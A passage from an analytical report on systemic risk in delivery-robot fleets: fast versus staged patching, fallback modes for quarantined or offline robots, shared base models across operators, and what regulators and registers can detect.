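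PHP released the fix on 21 October, the day after identifiers for the flaws began to circulate online. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the release. No wave of successful attacks followed at first. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this partly to a plan that sent fixes privately to the largest web hosts before the public release, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

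Releasing updates too quickly also carries risks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete.

Whittaker also reports that AI is rapidly speeding up the discovery of flaws and that its speed at exploiting them surprised people in cybersecurity. Two teams reporting the same flaw on the same day suggests that an attacker could find it at about the same time. Releasing an update in rings can help the attacker, who may compare the old and new files on an updated robot, work out what changed and attack the robots still waiting for the update.

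Let a be the daily chance of a successful fleet-wide attack, T the days that the rings would add, and b the chance that the update contains a fleet-wide fault that the rings would catch. If both events would do equal harm, the operator should bypass the normal schedule when

aT > b.

This slightly overstates the case for speed, because some robots receive the fix before the last ring does. If b is 2% and T is 17 days, the threshold is a daily attack risk of about 0.12%. The operator can only guess these numbers, but the risk may rise far above the threshold once a working attack is public.

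Bypassing the schedule should mean shortening the rings, not removing them. Ten robots could run the fix for an hour and 100 for four more hours before it goes to the rest. Robots would then wait a total of 191 robot-days instead of 14,170, and the first ten would still reveal a fault that stops robots at start-up. These rules are reasonable for deciding when to do this:

- Attackers are using the flaw, or a working attack is public, and it can reach the robots.
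- No temporary measure, such as closing a network port or avoiding certain streets, would give enough protection in the meantime.
- The update contains only the repair.
- Engineers have tested rollback on every device class, and a robot can recover without a technician.
- A named person approves the decision, and the usual checks continue after the release.

Flaws in a model rarely justify skipping the normal release rings, because a hurried retraining can change the model's behaviour everywhere. In one of Hao and colleagues' experiments, a model adapted to fog was right on 67% of foggy images but 27% of clear ones. A model adapted to clear images was right on 75% of the clear ones. If a sticker makes the robots wrongly see a clear path, the operator can slow them down or keep them off the affected streets that day, then release the retrained model through the normal rings.

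An accurate inventory also saves time. When the PHP fixes appeared, administrators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and how to confirm that the patch had installed, as InfoQ reported in *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An operator with recent attestation reports could answer both questions quickly for most of its robots.

### What a robot should do while quarantined or offline

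Operators restrict a quarantined robot because it may be faulty or compromised, whereas an offline robot may be healthy. Operators have little tested guidance on how devices should behave when attestation is unavailable, which functions they should keep and how they can regain trust. Oesch and colleagues list these as open research questions.

Stopping is a sensible default for one robot, but it causes much more obstruction when a whole fleet stops at once. If crews collect 25 robots an hour, 1,000 robots block the pavements for about 20 robot-hours in total when they stop on separate occasions, and 20,000 when they all stop together. The suspected lost connection in Wuhan would be an example of a simultaneous stop. An offline robot can't detect whether others are offline too, so its default has to be acceptable even if every other robot does the same.

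Robots therefore need a limited mode of operation between normal service and a complete stop. *Rethinking AI/ML for Air Interface in Wireless Networks* (2025), a position paper, suggests switching to a smaller model or turning off the AI function when a model performs badly. A delivery robot could drive slowly on familiar pavements, avoid road crossings, or use a simple distance sensor and a separate brake controller to move to the pavement's edge.

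| Situation | If it affects one robot | If it affects many at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection, model recently verified | Finish the delivery slowly, then return to base | Do the same, and pause new deliveries |
| Verification server unavailable | Continue until the model key expires | Extend the keys, and let them expire at different times |
| Robot fails verification | Move to the pavement's edge under the separate controller and wait | Check the verification server before stopping more robots |
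| New version behaves badly | Return to the previous version | Roll back in groups, robots near crossings first |

Automatic quarantine also gives an attacker a way to stop the fleet. Oesch and colleagues warn that anyone who can deliberately set off a tamper alarm could disable the device just when people depend on it. The operator could let its software quarantine up to 20 robots an hour and require a person to approve any more. This cap would also limit the harm from a mistake in the quarantine rules, but in a real attack it would leave some compromised robots moving for longer.

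To return a robot to service, the operator can reinstall its software, replace its keys, verify what it has loaded and check its answers to test inputs. A robot that has been offline for two months needs similar care even if nobody suspects a problem. It may have to update directly from version 4.1 to 4.3, and the operator may have tested only the update from 4.2 in the release rings.

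## Tracking shared models across many operators

An operator can inventory its own robots and keep each model family within its share limit, but it can't see which models other companies' robots run. If those companies buy models built on the same base, one flaw can stop robots of every brand on the same day, even though each company has kept to its own limit.

Suppose five operators each run 1,000 robots in one city. Each operator buys from two suppliers and gives neither more than 60% of its fleet. Suppliers P, Q and R fine-tuned the same public base model, while S and T each trained their own from scratch.

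| Operator | First supplier | Second supplier | Robots that depend on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, 600 robots | S, 400 robots | 600 |
| 2 | Q, 500 robots | T, 500 robots | 500 |
| 3 | P, 400 robots | Q, 600 robots | 1,000 |
| 4 | R, 600 robots | S, 400 robots | 600 |
| 5 | R, 500 robots | T, 500 robots | 500 |

Models derived from the base model run on 3,200 of the 5,000 robots, or 64%. Operator 3 could use fingerprinting tests to discover that its two suppliers share a base. The other four operators would find that they were within their 60% limits even if they knew every model's parent. A city official who added up the robots by supplier would also be reassured, because the largest supplier has only 22%.

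The five limits also depend on the same spare capacity. Suppose each operator's crews can collect 25 robots an hour and the operators help one another in an emergency. If only Operator 1's 600 robots stop, the combined crews can collect them in about 5 hours. If the base model fails and all 3,200 robots stop, collecting them takes nearly 26 hours.

No single operator has enough reason to fix this. If Operator 1 moved 200 robots from P to S, a failure of the base model would block the pavements for 4,960 fewer robot-hours. Operator 1's own robots account for 2,880 of those hours, and the other four companies would get the benefit of the remaining 2,080 without contributing. Nagaraj and Lee derive a general version of this result for AI agents that can spread harm to one another. When each company decides for itself, it spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the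 harm can spread.

### The St. Gallen and Zurich study

The University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published a study of this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, on 23 November 2026. The university's researchers interviewed 50 experts between July and September, and the joint team then developed a framework for sorting AI risks.

Losses can spread in two ways, according to the study described in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even without a common provider or an outage. Correlation is harder to notice, and may be detected only when similar claims, complaints or lawsuits accumulate at unrelated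 companies. The five operators have a concentration problem that looks like a correlation problem, because the three suppliers' names hide the common model.

The framework has four zones, based on how well people understand a risk and how widely the losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once
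- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can determine well in advance

Risks can move between zones as controls change. A flaw in the robots' base model would probably belong in the last zone until someone has a list of the products derived from it, and in the second zone after that.

The study recommends that companies map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, make someone accountable for each system and limit what the systems may do. It also recommends that they test whether they can override an AI decision, switch to an alternative or keep critical work going without AI. For a robot operator, mapping would mean asking P and Q which model they started from and which data and services they depend on.

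The study does not estimate how likely such failures are. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study measured neither their frequency nor their cost, and Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) describes the zones as purely conceptual. The study's main example of a shared dependency is the CrowdStrike outage, which did not involve AI.

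Zurich also has a commercial interest in the subject, and 36 of the 50 people interviewed were its own executives. The study treats rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible early warnings that a risk is becoming unmanageable, but insurers set those terms themselves. In August 2026, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites, several insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and were not adding exclusions. Even so, an insurer with many customers may be among the first to see the same fault in several companies' claims, and it loses money if it has treated those customers as independent.

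### What financial authorities can see

Financial authorities have done more than most regulators to count shared suppliers, and their experience shows how hard it is to tell which model a firm uses from its supplier's name.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot make rules that bind them. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect data on how financial firms use AI, usually by surveying them. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none more often. Only a few collect data on whether different firms' AI systems behave alike.

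The FSB lists indicators that authorities could adopt. Several concern suppliers, such as the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers. Another is the number of firms using each common pre-trained model, which would give the total in the robot example. The FSB calls this a proxy because two firms can use the same model for different things and never fail together. Direct measures, such as stress tests of how firms' models interact, were not available when the FSB reported.

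Some of the best public figures come from a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms reported that third parties had implemented 33% of their AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main model providers, the top three made up 44% of the answers, up from 18%. These figures suggest growing concentration, but they don't show how many firms share a model, because one provider can sell several unrelated models and several providers can sell versions of the same one.

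Inconsistent labels also distort such surveys. The FSB found that when firms modify a bought model themselves, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. If Operators 4 and 5 fine-tuned R's model further and called the result "internally developed", a survey that traced every other model correctly would count the base model on 2,100 robots (42% of the city's total) instead of 3,200 (64%).

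Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, they must also list important subcontractors. EU supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical and then oversee those suppliers directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

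A register of contracts can easily miss a base model. The FSB notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract with the developer. If P, Q and R had downloaded their base model for free, its developer would be neither a supplier nor a subcontractor, so a DORA-style register of all five fleets might not list the model.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as critical, and regulators' rules for such suppliers took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must report serious incidents and map the technology and supply chain behind each important service. That map could include a base model, but the rules cover only designated suppliers.

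### What vehicle regulators can see

Carmakers' records under UN Regulation 156 identify software versions but not a model's parent. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, along with the version of the driving system. If a company claims that the version is confidential, NHTSA withholds it from the public data, so outsiders can't use the data to check whether two brands' crashes involved related software.

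US recall rules come closer to tracing a shared part. When several carmakers have installed the same defective equipment, the equipment's manufacturer must file a report, and each carmaker must file one for its own vehicles. These reports could link brands that bought a driving system from the same company. But they are filed only after someone has found the defect and traced it to the shared part, and it is unclear who would report a flaw in a free public model.

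*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation of self-driving vehicles tends to focus on testing and certification before use. A regulator that certifies one system at a time could have good reason to approve each of P's, Q's and R's models, yet never learn that they share a base.

| Source of information | What it collects | Who reports | Does it identify the underlying model? |
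|---|---|---|---|
| FSB's proposed indicator | Number of firms using each widely used pre-trained model | Financial firms, to national authorities | Yes, if firms know it and label it consistently |
| UK survey, 2024 | Main providers of models, data and cloud services | Financial firms | No, only the provider |
| DORA register | Contracts with technology suppliers and important subcontractors | Financial firms | Not required |
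| UK rules on critical suppliers | Serious incidents, and a map of what each service depends on | Designated suppliers | Possibly, in the map |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software versions relevant to a vehicle's approval | Carmakers | No |
| US crash reports | Crashes and the version of the driving system | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | No, only the version |
| US recall reports | The defect and the vehicles affected | Vehicle and equipment makers | Only if the maker traces the defect to it |

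Probably none of these rules cover pavement robots, so a city that wanted the total for its own streets would have to ask operators for it, perhaps as a condition of their permits.

### Testing every supplier's model on the same scenes

One proposal is to audit the whole population of models for shared errors. Toups and colleagues did something close to this when they compared rival commercial services using only the services' answers. A city could do the same without learning any supplier's secrets:

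1. A testing laboratory collects labelled street scenes and keeps them private.
2. Every supplier's model labels all the scenes, on the supplier's own hardware if necessary.
3. Operators report how many robots run each model.
4. For each scene, the laboratory adds up the shares of the models that got it wrong.

If s_m is model m's share of the city's robots, and e_mi is 1 when model m gets scene i wrong and 0 when it doesn't, the share of robots that would fail on scene i is

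F_i = Σ s_m e_mi.

F_i is 0.20 + 0.22 + 0.22, or 64%, for a snowy scene on which P, Q and R fail, and 16% for a scene on which only S fails. The average of F_i over all scenes is the average error rate, which does not measure shared failure. The laboratory should therefore report how many scenes would stop more than, say, half of the city's robots.

This kind of audit can find errors shared by models with no common parent. A list of parents could miss some of the risk, because Ross and colleagues found that capability predicted correlated behaviour better than a shared supplier did. But the laboratory can find only the errors that its scenes trigger, so it would almost certainly miss a backdoor in the base model. It would also need new scenes regularly, because suppliers could train on the old ones.

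The FSB suggests another method, which is to look for signs of shared dependence in ordinary data. It cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and in the variance of returns. If the market changes when a service goes down, that change is evidence of how many traders depended on it. Outages would not reveal shared dependence among robots that run their models onboard, because those robots keep working when the developer's servers fail.

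### Registering each model's parents

Disclosing each model's parent would show which models may share flaws that no test scene triggers. In 2023, Stanford researchers started Ecosystem Graphs, a public catalogue of the links between datasets, models and the products built on them. It relies largely on public information, so it can't include parents that suppliers don't disclose. AI bills of materials can also omit parents, because naming them is optional.

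To count the devices that share a parent model, an authority needs to know each product's parent and how many devices run that product. Each supplier could file the hash of the original base model, and each operator could file how many robots run each product. P, Q and R would file the same hash, and the authority would add up their 3,200 robots. If the base was fine-tuned from an older model, suppliers would need to file the whole chain of models. The authority could check a sample of the filings with fingerprinting tests.

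Such a register would help most when somebody finds a flaw in the base model. The authority could warn only the affected operators before the news became public, much as PHP's developers sent fixes to the largest web hosts first. It could also suspend only the robots that carry the flaw. Without the register, it may have to restrict every operator, as China did when it stopped issuing permits to the whole industry after one company's stoppage.

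Nagaraj and Lee want authorities to go further and limit dependence on any one foundation model before anything goes wrong. They argue that monitoring can't remove the shared risk.

### Objections to a shared register

Suppliers may refuse to disclose which model they built on, because a customer who learns that an expensive product is a lightly altered free model may stop paying for it. Reed and colleagues think confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks doesn't reach the companies using AI. They would extend regulation to developers and intermediaries, in proportion to what each knows and controls, but keep the company using the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI services to many such companies, funded their work. Filing hashes with an authority in confidence would partly address suppliers' objection, but anyone with a public model's file can calculate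 its hash and use it to identify the model. Some suppliers may not know their model's full ancestry, and should be able to file "unknown".

A register would also help attackers by showing them which model to study. An attacker who can extort €200 for every robot stopped would earn at most €220,000 from a flaw in one supplier's model, and at most €640,000 from a flaw in the base model. Secrecy gives limited protection, because attackers can already buy robots of several brands and compare their models, but it does make more work for them. The authority could keep the list of names off the internet and publish only the combined share of the most common base.

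The hardest objection to limiting shared models is that operators may be right to choose the same one, just as a single operator may be right to run only its best variant. If models built on the common base mislabel 1% of images and the others 1.5%, a citywide limit of 30% on any one base would force 1,700 robots onto the less accurate models and raise the city's average error rate from 1.18% to 1.35%. The city would also have to decide which operators must switch. A charge that rises with a base model's total share could settle this, because the operators with the cheapest alternatives would switch first. Insurers could create a similar incentive through premiums if they knew which base models their customers used.
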